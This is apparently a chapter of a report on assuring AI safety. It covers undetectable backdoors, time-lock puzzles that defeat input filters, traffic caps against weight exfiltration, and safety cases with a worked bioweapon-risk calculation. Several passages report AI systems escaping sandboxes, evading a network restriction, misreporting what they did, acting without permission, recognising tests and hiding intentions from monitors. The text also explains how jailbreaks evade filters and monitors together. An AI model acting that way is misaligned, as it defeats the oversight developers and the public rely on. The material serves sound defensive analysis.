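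Later researchers have extended the method to larger models. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers some language models, under stronger cryptographic assumptions, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) covers modern image classifiers. However, according to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), one of the 2022 backdoors is so weak that people without the key can manipulate the model more effectively than its creator can with the key.

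These results assume that someone deliberately planted the backdoor and controlled the code or the random numbers. They do not show that honestly trained models contain anything similar. An outsider who can only slip examples into the training data has less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that if the secret enters the model only through the labels on those examples, a defender with access to the weights can reconstruct the secret from as many labelled examples as the attacker used, though obtaining that many may be difficult.

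Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, prove that defenders can sometimes remove or weaken a backdoor without detecting it, though this depends on the task the model performs. The 2022 paper suggests checking the training itself, using random numbers that the inspector supplies. This would make training much more expensive, and it suits customers who hand over a standard procedure and need only computing power. Leading AI developers design their own procedures, and the paper leaves that case unsolved. A regulator may therefore be unable to certify a finished model by inspection if it does not trust the developer, even with full access to the weights.

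### Requests that no fast filter can recognise

Developers often put a small, fast filter in front of a large model to block dangerous requests. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models no such filter can block them all. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a set amount of computation to open. An attacker locks a harmful request inside a puzzle and disguises the puzzle as an ordinary prompt. The model has enough computing time to open the puzzle and carry out the request. A filter that runs much faster than the model does not have enough time to open it, and cannot distinguish the disguised prompt from an innocent one.

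The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist and that the filter runs significantly faster than the model, has no access to its internals, and must let ordinary prompts through. If the model shares a secret key with the attacker, even much slower filters fail. Ball and colleagues built the model in their proof to solve such puzzles, and they admit that it may be contrived. Their result therefore gives no failure rate for the filters on real products, and a developer may have a good filter for its own model. But the developer cannot cite a general proof that filters work, because no such proof is available.

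They also prove a result about filters on a model's answers, which holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. They assume that harmful answers can look exactly like harmless ones to any efficient filter. That is plausible for a long business plan with a subtle bad effect, but less so for plainly written laboratory instructions, which an expert would recognise. The theorem is therefore a weaker argument against using output filters to block help with biological weapons.

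The main theorem does not apply to slower filters or to filters that examine the model's internal activity. But a filter as capable as the model takes about as much computing power to run, and its developer would also have to show that the filter is trustworthy.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to build AI systems around proofs from the start. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed a way to do this in 2023, and in 2024 they joined Dalrymple, Russell, Bengio and others in describing a family of approaches called guaranteed safe AI. Each approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof or a numerical bound showing that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

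For a self-driving car, the world model describes the road, the sensors and how other vehicles might move, and the specification might forbid collisions. The verifier tries to prove that the driving software avoids collisions in every situation the world model allows. The car also monitors whether the world model's assumptions still hold, and switches to a simpler backup system when they don't. The driving software can be a neural network that nobody understands, as long as the verifier can still prove that it avoids collisions.

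To get from a proof about the world model to a claim about the world, the developer has to allow for errors in the model. Suppose that the chance of the world model being wrong is at most ε at each step, and that the verifier has proved the system safe for n steps. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, the system will then meet the specification in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

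If ε is one in a million and the task has 1,000 steps, the probability is at least 99.9%. For a service that took a billion steps a year, the illustrative self-replication claim would need an ε of about one in 10¹⁶, which is too small to confirm by any amount of observation. The developer would need a setting simple and well controlled enough for established engineering or physics to justify the number.

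Dalrymple and colleagues would accept a complete proof, a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure, or an estimate that becomes exact as the verifier uses more computing power. They would not accept tests alone, however standardised. They also point to easier targets that need no model of human society, such as proving that nobody can log into a computer without the right credentials.

### Whether anyone can model the physical world

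Critics such as Andrew Dickson object that the physical world is too complex to model accurately enough for proofs about it to mean much. Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of this in a footnote. Even with a perfect theory of physics, a verifier could not tell whether a molecule is toxic without measurements of human cells, because toxicity depends on the state of those cells.

Their first reply is that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee by the right amount. This is sound, but in a complicated setting the guarantee could be too weak to satisfy anyone. They also argue that an AI system able to carry out elaborate and dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so accurate models must be possible. That doesn't follow so easily, because an attacker needs only one plan to work and can correct mistakes along the way, while a guarantee has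 to cover every plan the system might try.

They add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least puts them in writing. This is their most persuasive reply, because inspectors can check a written assumption, as the seL4 project did when it later verified the compiler's output. But a written assumption can still be false, and people have hacked some formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. To deal with this, Tegmark and Omohundro proposed building up from simple verified devices that reveal any tampering.

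People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the verifier should allow for every way a person might behave, without trying to predict which one will occur. This works for a door that has to stay locked whatever anyone types on the keypad, but not for advice about biology. Some imaginable reader could misuse almost any page of a virology textbook, so a verifier that allowed for every reader would reject the whole book.

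### What the research had produced by late 2026

Dalrymple went on to lead Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA originally wanted to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to limit the risks of other AI agents, with guarantees like those for nuclear power and passenger aircraft. According to its *Safeguarded AI* funding page, ARIA set aside £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning this required.

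In November 2025, ARIA (2025) announced that it had stopped the selection for that award because it expected many of the capabilities to arrive soon without its help. It put more effort into tools for writing specifications and checking proofs, and later shifted its planned applications towards cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* describes an open-source toolkit that large numbers of AI agents would use to produce verified software and other designs "at unprecedented speed and scale". In 2026, under new leadership, the agency still planned to turn its tools into open, usable infrastructure.

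The change of direction is sensible, since proofs are expensive mainly because they need so much expert labour. Trustworthy Systems has put the cost of producing verified software at $200 to $400 a line, or at least $200 million for a program of a million lines. If AI agents can write the proofs, that cost could fall a lot, and a small, trusted checker can catch their mistakes. Better-verified software would also give hacking agents fewer flaws to exploit. However, a toolkit for verifying ordinary software falls far short of a guarantee about a language model, which would still require someone to define "help" and "weapon".

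Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’* quoted Dalrymple in January 2026 as saying that the science needed to make advanced systems reliable is "just not likely to materialise in time given the economic pressure". He recommended controlling and reducing the damage as the next best thing.

### A limit on traffic

Some properties are provable because they do not depend on what the model does. Suppose that a model's weights take up 2,000 gigabytes (GB) and that the developer caps all traffic leaving its computers at 10 GB a day. The shortest time in which a full copy could leave is

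2,000 GB ÷ 10 GB a day = 200 days

The model's intelligence makes no difference to this. An agent might hide pieces of its weights in ordinary-looking answers to customers, but those answers count towards the cap too. The program that enforces the cap can be very simple, since it only has to add up the data sent that day and block anything that would take the total above 10 GB. Engineers could therefore realistically verify it as they did seL4.

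The bound holds only if all outgoing data passes through the device that counts it and the count starts before anything has leaked. It does not cover data that leaves on an employee's hard drive or through a forgotten backup line, or an intruder who can reprogram the device. The allowance must also cover all sites combined. If the developer stores the weights at ten sites and each has its own 10 GB allowance, a copy could leave in 20 days.

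The bound also assumes a size for the copy. Engineers often make models much smaller, and only slightly worse, by storing each weight less precisely. An agent might also train a small model on its own answers and send that out instead. The table shows how smaller copies change the bound, using illustrative sizes.

| What leaves | Size | Minimum time at 10 GB a day | Highest daily cap that prevents it for a year |
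|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 2,000 GB | 200 days | 5.4 GB |
| Weights stored at a quarter of the precision | 500 GB | 50 days | 1.3 GB |
| Small model trained on the original's answers | 60 GB | 6 days | 0.16 GB |

Under a cap of 10 GB a day, even the full weights could leak in 200 days, so the cap does not support a 12-month guarantee. The developer would have to lower the cap or be confident of noticing the leak within that time. A low cap also limits how much output customers can receive. Shared among a million customers, 10 GB a day allows each about 10,000 bytes, or some 1,700 words. A company that also sends out images and video would need a far higher cap, which would shorten the minimum time for a leak in proportion.

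The cap does not stop an agent from copying a public model instead of its own weights. Preventing that requires a different limit, such as a verified list of the computers the agent may contact. Such a list would also prevent the agent from breaking directly into any other computer, as long as nothing on the approved computers relays its commands.

No comparable limit could block advice about biological weapons. Twenty pages of instructions take up about 60,000 bytes, so a day's allowance of 10 GB could carry more than 160,000 copies. A cap low enough to stop one copy would stop the product from answering anyone. Limiting some other physical quantity would not work either, because a dangerous answer and a harmless one can have the same length, use the same vocabulary and take the same computing power. They differ in what the text means and who is reading it, and a verifier would need a specification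 of both.

A later step towards a weapon is easier to limit provably. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers, the machines that make genetic material to order, that provably cannot produce certain pathogens. The specification could be a list of sequences, which a machine can compare exactly. Such machines would make a model's dangerous advice less useful without preventing the model from giving it, and they would protect people only if most manufacturers took part and the list included the pathogen someone was trying to make.

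### Chips that demand a proof

Russell wants to move the check into hardware. He has asked chipmakers to build a lock that would block any program that came without a proof that it complied with the rules. In the January 2026 webinar, he argued that chips are easier to control than software because making advanced ones takes tens of thousands of engineers and equipment worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so an outlaw could not easily set up a separate supply. He compared the check to the certificates web browsers use to decide which sites to trust. Stellar Moments reports that the hardware and security specialists he consulted were "reasonably optimistic".

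The idea relies on proofs being far easier to check than to find. The developer finds the proof once, and each chip only has to confirm that every step follows from the one before. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a proof checker can be written in a few hundred lines of code, which is short enough for people to inspect. Because the chip does the checking, nobody has to ask an authority for permission each time. Russell expects the system to block ordinary malicious software as well, because it could not carry a valid proof.

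The biggest difficulty is that nobody has proofs of this kind for today's large models. A chip that enforced the rule strictly would not run any of them. Russell might welcome that, but the companies that buy the chips would not. If the chip instead accepted proofs of an easier property, such as a limit on network access, it would run the models, but the guarantee would cover only that property.

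A central authority would also have to write the specification that every proof must satisfy and correct any mistakes in it, even though, as Russell points out, checking a proof needs no such authority. Whoever could update the specification on every chip would have considerable power, and attackers would have good reason to steal it.

A chip also cannot easily distinguish AI from other software, because a language model runs mostly as a long series of multiplications, much like a weather forecast. Developers could disguise a model as something else if the rule applied only to AI, but extending it to all software would mean that almost every existing program needed a proof. Programs that run other programs, such as web browsers, create another loophole. A proof that the browser works correctly does not cover the code it later downloads, unless the browser also requires a proof before running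 that code.

Simpler locks would avoid most of these problems. Dalrymple and colleagues mention AI chips that work only in a certain place, stop after a set time, or can be slowed down or turned off remotely. Engineers could specify and verify these functions without understanding the model. Remote shutdown could stop an escaped copy if someone had noticed the copy and it were running on such chips.

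## Building a safety case and judging it

Test results cover some attackers and some tasks, and proofs cover a few controls, such as a cap on network traffic. To promise that a whole product won't help anyone make a biological weapon, a developer has to combine such evidence with expert judgement and explain why the combination is enough. A safety case is the document that sets out this argument. It starts with a main claim and divides it into smaller claims until a test, a proof or an expert can support each one. The developer also has to list its assumptions, including any that nobody has checked.

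*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four components: objectives, argument, evidence and scope. The objective has to be an outcome, namely that the system is safe enough, so a developer who shows only that it followed a standard or used the best available tests has not made a safety case. The scope states the conditions under which the argument holds, so a case for a model used with its developer's filters would no longer apply if the developer published the weights.

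### Origins in nuclear power, defence and offshore oil

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). The Ministry of Defence later wrote it into a standard, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) quotes as requiring a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case". After explosions on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that offshore operators in British waters submit safety cases, and regulations made this compulsory in 1992. Carmakers, healthcare providers and builders of high-rise blocks have since adopted the method. Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom, so that a reviewer can see which claim each test supports.

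The best-known criticism of safety cases also comes from Britain. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a competent safety case would have revealed the danger. Its writers had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the case as paperwork. An AI company faces the same temptation when it writes a case for a model it has already trained and plans to launch within weeks. A reviewer can check for this problem by asking which test result would have stopped the release.

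### The published templates

*Safety cases: How to justify the safety of advanced AI systems*, a 2024 paper by Joshua Clymer and three colleagues, sorts the possible arguments into four types. The developer can argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, or that it is trustworthy enough not to try. These match the "cannot", "would be stopped" and "will not" claims discussed earlier. The fourth type, deference, is for systems too advanced for people to assess, where the developer relies on the judgment of an AI adviser it has reason to trust. Anthropic moved slightly in that direction when it had Claude review millions of transcripts for misconduct by Claude.

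Arthur Goemans and colleagues (2024) wrote a template for making the inability argument about cyberattacks. A developer using it lists the ways a model could help attackers, turns each into test tasks, and argues from the model's failures that it does not add unacceptable risk. The template still suits weaker models, but developers cannot make this argument for a model that takes over simulated company networks, as Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra have done.

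Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, begin where the inability argument ends. They assume that the unprotected model gives meaningful help, and argue that safeguards keep the expected harm below a threshold. Their argument needs three main claims:

- The model can add serious risk only by helping novices along one identified route to harm.
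- The risk on that route stays below the threshold as long as the safeguards work and the developer follows its own procedures.
- The safeguards will stay in place for as long as the product is on sale.

A novice here is someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. To test the safeguards, the developer pays a red team to get answers to a set of dangerous questions and records how long each answer takes. Banning the red team's accounts would interrupt the work, so the developer tells the red team when it would have banned them and adds the time a second team needed to get a new account.

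Parts of this template are also out of date. The first claim no longer fits the leading models, because Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 can probably speed up expert teams as well as novices. Clymer and colleagues also argued that test results were representative partly because language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests. That was reasonable in May 2025 but is harder to defend now that models often recognise tests. The method remains usable for novices, but a developer would need a separate case for experts. A few answers could be enough for an expert who lacks one detail to cause great harm, and the researchers concede that their case is difficult to justify where that is possible.

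### A worked case for biological weapons

The illustrative weapons claim limited how much a system may help volunteers on stand-in tasks. A regulator would also want to know how that help affects the risk of real attacks. The top claim in this example is therefore that the system will add less than one in 10,000 to the chance of a successful biological attack by a novice in the 12 months after release. All the numbers are invented.

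The developer first estimates how much the unprotected model would help an attacker. Suppose it estimates, from laboratory trials and expert judgement, that the model would raise a serious attempt's chance of success by one percentage point, from 0.2% to 1.2%. This is less than the improvement a trial might find on single tasks, because a real attacker also has to find materials and combine the tasks alone. If experts expect two serious attempts a year, the unprotected model would add 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 successful attacks a year, or one every 50 years.

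The next step is to estimate how strong the safeguards are. Suppose that, judging by the red team's results, one novice in ten would find a jailbreak that works on most of the questions an attacker needs to ask.

Even a working jailbreak takes time to use. An attacker who needs 150 answers and asks for ten a day would finish in 15 days with the unprotected model. If rewording questions and replacing banned accounts adds 45 days, the same progress takes 60. In Clymer and colleagues' model, safeguards delay an attacker without changing what he or she eventually learns:

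chance of success after (r ÷ Q + E) days with safeguards = chance after r ÷ Q days without them

Here r is the number of requests, Q the number an attacker makes per day, and E the days lost to the safeguards. The developer then needs an estimate of how long attackers would persist. Suppose one in four would keep going for 60 days and the others would give up before learning anything useful.

The last layer is detection. Sixty days of suspicious questions give the developer's monitoring many chances to notice an account. Suppose that it identifies nine attackers in ten and shuts them out before they have the answers they need, so that one in ten escapes notice. The remaining risk is

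0.02 × 0.1 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.00005

or one in 20,000 a year. That is half the limit, and the case succeeds.

### When two layers fail together

The multiplication was valid only if a jailbreak that defeats the filters is no more likely than any other question to escape the monitor. But the filters and the monitor may both be language models trained on similar examples, and a question disguised as routine vaccine research could get past both. If a share c of the jailbreaks that defeat the filters also evades the monitor, the monitor misses c + (1 − c) × 0.1 of the attackers who use them.

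| Situation | Added chance of an attack in a year |
|---|---|
| Filters and monitor fail independently | 1 in 20,000 |
| One working jailbreak in nine also blinds the monitor | 1 in 10,000 |
| Half of them do | 1 in 3,600 |
| All of them do | 1 in 2,000 |
| A universal jailbreak is public for one month | 1 in 4,700 |

The case fails if more than one in nine jailbreaks evade the monitor. The developer can test for this by checking whether the monitor caught each of the red team's successful jailbreaks. To stay within the limit, the monitor may miss no more than 20% of them. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, if the monitor caught all of 14 successful jailbreaks, the developer could be 95% confident that it meets this requirement, provided that those jailbreaks resemble the ones real attackers would use.

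The last row describes a different shared failure, in which someone publishes a universal jailbreak. Novices then no longer need to find their own or spend 45 days on it, so two layers fail at once. If the developer needs a month to repair the safeguards, the year's total is more than twice the limit. To stay within the limit, the developer would have to finish the repair in about nine days.

Clymer and colleagues also allow a month for the response, but their result is more reassuring. In their simulation, the risk took three months to exceed the threshold after a universal jailbreak appeared, because attackers needed time to succeed. Their model assumes that a novice makes a fixed number of requests a day and gains little from making more. The table assumes that the monitor still shuts out nine in ten of the people who start an attempt during that month, and that the rest get all the answers.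 This is the more cautious assumption, because an attacker could collect 150 answers in an afternoon and still have them after the jailbreak was fixed. The monitor would also have much less time to detect an attacker who worked that fast. If it caught nobody during that month, the year's figure would rise to about one in 600.

### How a reviewer attacks a case

Safety engineers use "defeater" to mean a reason to doubt a claim or to doubt that the evidence supports it. A good reviewer looks for defeaters before checking the arithmetic, and can start with hidden assumptions. The worked case assumed two serious attempts a year whether or not the system is on sale. Clymer and colleagues also treat the number of attempts as fixed, but more people might try if a system made an attack look feasible. The researchers admit that some of their assumptions are false and argue that developers can compensate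 by using cautious numbers, so a reviewer would ask how cautious each number is.

The worked case may also count one obstacle twice. A novice who gives up because no jailbreak works could be counted among the nine in ten whom the filters stop and again among the three in four who lose patience. The developer would then have no grounds for dividing the risk by four to account for lost patience.

The evidence, like the product, can contain shared causes of failure. Six claims in the 2025 template rest at least partly on expert assessment, including the choice of test questions and the estimates of how attackers behave. If the same few people make all these judgements, one mistaken belief could weaken several claims that look independent in the diagram. The template sets stricter conditions for the red team. Red team members earn large sums for breaking the safeguards and hold no shares in the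 company, and the developer does not train the model on their attacks except through ordinary repairs.

Omitted counterevidence is the hardest flaw for a reviewer to find, because the developer chooses what goes into the safety case, much as OpenAI chose which test results to mention when it announced GPT-6 Astra. A reviewer therefore needs access to failed tests, discarded runs and any objections from staff.

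Some claims in a safety case are about the developer's own conduct. In the template, the claim that the developer will correct a dangerous product within a month rests on the developer's policy. A policy is weak evidence of what a developer will do, and records of drills or real incidents would be better. Clymer and colleagues recommend holding drills before release.

### How much confidence a case deserves

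Suppose a safety case depends on ten claims and a reviewer is 95% sure of each. If the doubts are independent, the reviewer should be only about 60% sure that all ten are true. To be 95% sure of all ten, the reviewer would need to be about 99.5% sure of each.

Small doubts matter even more when the case concludes that a risk is tiny. The worked case put the risk at one in 20,000 a year, but without working safeguards the model would add one attack every 50 years, or 0.02 a year. If there is a 1% chance that the argument is wrong in a way that makes the safeguards useless, that alone adds 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 to the annual risk, or one in 5,000. A reviewer who is 99% sure of the argument therefore cannot accept the top claim. To accept it, the reviewer would need the chance of such an error to be below about one in 400.

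In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and Krook (2025) used a method called Assurance 2.0 to quantify confidence in a real template, an inability argument about cyber misuse. They found this difficult, although the attempt could improve the case. They also propose a way for developers to decide which defeaters (possible flaws in the argument) to investigate first, which is probably more useful to a regulator than a precise percentage.

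Barrett and colleagues also propose having language models estimate confidence in the lowest-level claims by the Delphi method, in which experts normally give separate estimates, read one another's reasons and revise. Using language models makes the process easy to repeat and leaves a record of the reasoning. However, models trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people with different backgrounds.

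### Anthropic's verdicts in words

Anthropic states its conclusions about alignment (whether a model acts as its developer intends) in words. In its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, the company examined whether a model it uses heavily for its own work might sabotage that work, and rated the risk "very low but not negligible". It believed that the model had no dangerous, coherent goals and was not good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence. The rest of the argument depends on the second belief, because a sufficiently deceptive model could have passed the same audits. Anthropic deserves credit for stating that belief openly, since reviewers can then challenge it.

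In assessing Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic relied partly on a comparison with Fable 5, which it had judged to pose very low alignment risk. It found Opus 5 no more capable overall and saw no new worrying properties. This approach saves work and is reasonable for a similar model. But any mistake in the judgement of Fable 5 carries over to Opus 5, and a developer that kept comparing each model with the last could miss a gradual decline in safety. Anthropic also gave no number for "very low", so nobody can check it against a limit such as one in 10,000. Both assessments were made by Anthropic, of its own models.

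### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, for its latest models intended for release. The company also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. It cited the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity.

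OpenAI said it would now require stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, and it expanded its monitoring. Detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. The company estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. When the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who should pause the run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

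An incident soon tested that procedure. On 20 September, a model in training got past a network restriction and queried a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours. If this was a top-priority alert, staff exceeded their time limit by two hours. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI has since built a control that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The control shortens the delay after an order, but most of the two and a half hours in September may have passed before anyone gave one.

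OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Before resuming on 1 October, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found unknown software flaws, escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet, and OpenAI made repairs. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company's conclusion that it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This claim is modest because it doesn't rule out routes that take effort, and agents have shown that they will make that effort. The more important change was to train without live internet access, yet the whole interruption lasted only 11 days.

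### Safety cases for training

On 29 September, during that pause, OpenAI published guidelines called *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* quotes the company describing safety cases as "an aspirational north star". OpenAI said it was difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because each new level of ability brings unexpected complexity. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they do not address whether a finished product would help someone make a weapon.

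Many of the measures would still provide evidence for a later case. Developers should review their training tasks for loopholes, track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set limits on that rate above which work cannot proceed. They should store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them, which would help a reviewer look for omitted evidence against the safety case. The automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning, because a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning could learn to hide its intentions from the monitors.

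The guidelines also require approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Staff should record dissent and imagine in advance how the run could go wrong. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, calls the list far better than current practice, but doubts that following all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would most like to add a rule that an attempt counts as an incident even if the controls block it or the model abandons it. Such a rule would matter for a safety case because blocked attempts are the best evidence of how much the developer depends on its last layer of controls.

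By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced, and said that models had to pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use and then to customers. Approval still happens inside the company. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

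### A release refused

On 28 September, OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Internal tests had found the model less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and had not done, and more prone to go ahead with tasks without asking for permission, sometimes using unsafe outside tools. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Mint also reports that the new model was less inclined to give up on difficult tasks. A more persistent agent is more useful, but it may also be more likely to exceed its permission.

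The decision shows that a developer's own tests can stop a launch, but it is weaker evidence that they would stop a profitable one. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described it as a normal product decision because the model would not have been good for users. The company also still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, which was less than a month old. A popular model that could help make weapons would be a harder test. In the quoted remarks, Jain gives no pass mark, so an outsider cannot tell how far the model fell short or whether its predecessor would have met the same standard.

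OpenAI intended to train later GPT-6 models from the same base. By 1 December, the UK AI Security Institute had tested a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Who checked from outside

Press accounts of the GPT-6.1 decision cite only OpenAI's internal tests. Mint also reports results from the AI Security Institute, but those came from the earlier GPT-6 Astra, so they do not confirm the decision. OpenAI likewise relied on its own agents and engineers when it decided it could safely resume training in October.

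METR and the non-profit Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August to examine its monitoring system. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, and found several new weaknesses. They assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, before most of the changes that OpenAI announced in August. OpenAI says it has repaired the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this when they published in October.

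The terms of that review also limited what the public learned. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, and OpenAI could remove sensitive information from it. Unlike in some earlier reviews, they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. Their findings could help OpenAI improve its monitoring, but a regulator with only the summary would have little basis for judging a safety case.

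OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November, while California was suing it over loss of control of its agents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect this. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

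These assignments match several weak points a reviewer would look for in a case about a model's own conduct. None addresses the biological weapons claim, where the main questions are how many novices can defeat the filters and whether the monitor would catch those who do. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz. It could give outside reviewers a common standard for judging cases, although its founders are the companies whose products would be under review.

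## Writing the demand into law

Developers mostly decide whether their own safety cases are good enough. A law could give that decision to someone else, or at least punish a developer who decides badly. California's legislature tried the second approach in 2024 with Senate Bill 1047. The original bill demanded something like a guarantee, but the version the legislature passed required only reasonable care, and the governor vetoed it. California, New York and the European Union have since enacted laws on the most capable models, but none of these laws requires a guarantee.

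### SB 1047's first standard

State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, which only a handful of companies could afford, and to others that performed as well as those. Before training one, the developer would have to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the March version, this meant the developer could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one. The developer would certify this under penalty of perjury to a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division.

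The bill defined a hazardous capability as the ability to enable a weapon that caused mass casualties, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage, crimes by the model itself that did as much damage, or comparable threats to public safety.

This was a strict demand to show that a model *cannot* do something. It covered abilities that appeared only after outside experts had trained the model further, so a developer could not rely on the model's refusals. The test was also whether the harm would be much harder to cause without any model of this class, so a developer could not excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a competitor's.

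However, a developer that could not make the determination could still train and release the model. It had to protect the weights from theft, be able to shut the model down, write a safety protocol, test the finished model and add reasonable safeguards. The bill prohibited release only if an "unreasonable risk" remained. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that developers could not train a model until they had shown it was safe, but needed to train it to test it. The committee replied that developers only had to decide whether they could make the determination, and that most probably could not make it before training.

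The objection rested on a misreading of the bill, but the drafting made that mistake easy. The strictest phrase was at the centre of the text, although its only effect was to excuse a developer from other duties. An April version renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption", a more accurate name.

### From assurance to care

In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed the exemption, so every covered developer had the same duties. Under the new standard, described in the committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a developer's protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In August, Wiener changed the requirement to taking "reasonable care" to avoid producing such a model.

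| | March 2024 | June 2024 | August 2024 (final) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main standard | Reasonably exclude a hazardous capability, or apply safeguards | Reasonable assurance against unreasonable risk | Reasonable care to avoid unreasonable risk |
| Who received the developer's statement | Frontier Model Division | Frontier Model Division | Attorney General |
| Penalty for lying in it | Perjury | Perjury | Existing civil liability |
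| Outside approval before release | None | Accredited auditor's certificate, from 2028 | None |
| Maximum fine | 10% of development cost, then 30% | 10% of development cost, then 30% | 10% of computing cost, then 30%, and only after harm or an imminent threat |

A guarantee covers what the model does, whereas a duty of care covers how its developer behaves. Suppose a model helps someone make a weapon in a way no competent tester would have foreseen. Its developer would not have breached a duty of reasonable care, even though the model did what the law was meant to prevent. Under a guarantee, the developer would be in breach.

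Supporters of the bill gave this uncertainty as their reason for the change. Writing for one of the bill's sponsors in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin says that models can behave unexpectedly and that developers cannot foresee every harm. He adds that reasonable care is the most common standard in existing liability law. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) predicted that the change would make safety less rigorous but provide more legal certainty, because courts have applied the standard for hundreds of years.

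Brookings also blames a false claim about the bill. Opponents said that developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that no possible use of a model could cause a catastrophe, and researchers at Caltech called this virtually impossible. When the researchers wrote, the bill defined reasonable assurance as something short of "full certainty or practical certainty". A law demanding a guarantee would probably face the same attack, even if its text allowed for a failure rate.

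Critics made similar claims about the threat of perjury. CalChamber (2024) called the penalties excessively harsh, and the start-up investor Y Combinator promoted the idea that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. But in California, people commit perjury only if they state something they know to be false. Wiener replied that "good faith mistakes are not perjury". Brookings thinks that removing the penalty may have made little difference, since prosecutors rarely charge perjury.

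The change to enforcement mattered more. In earlier versions, the attorney general could fine a developer for careless practices before anyone was hurt. In the final version, fines applied only to a violation that had caused harm or an imminent threat. According to Brookings, Anthropic had asked for this change, and it significantly weakened the bill's protection. A court could still order a developer to stop, but existing California law allowed this only to prevent irreparable injury. A fine is nearly useless after a harm such as a pandemic, so the bill's value would have depended on those court orders.

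### What the final text covered

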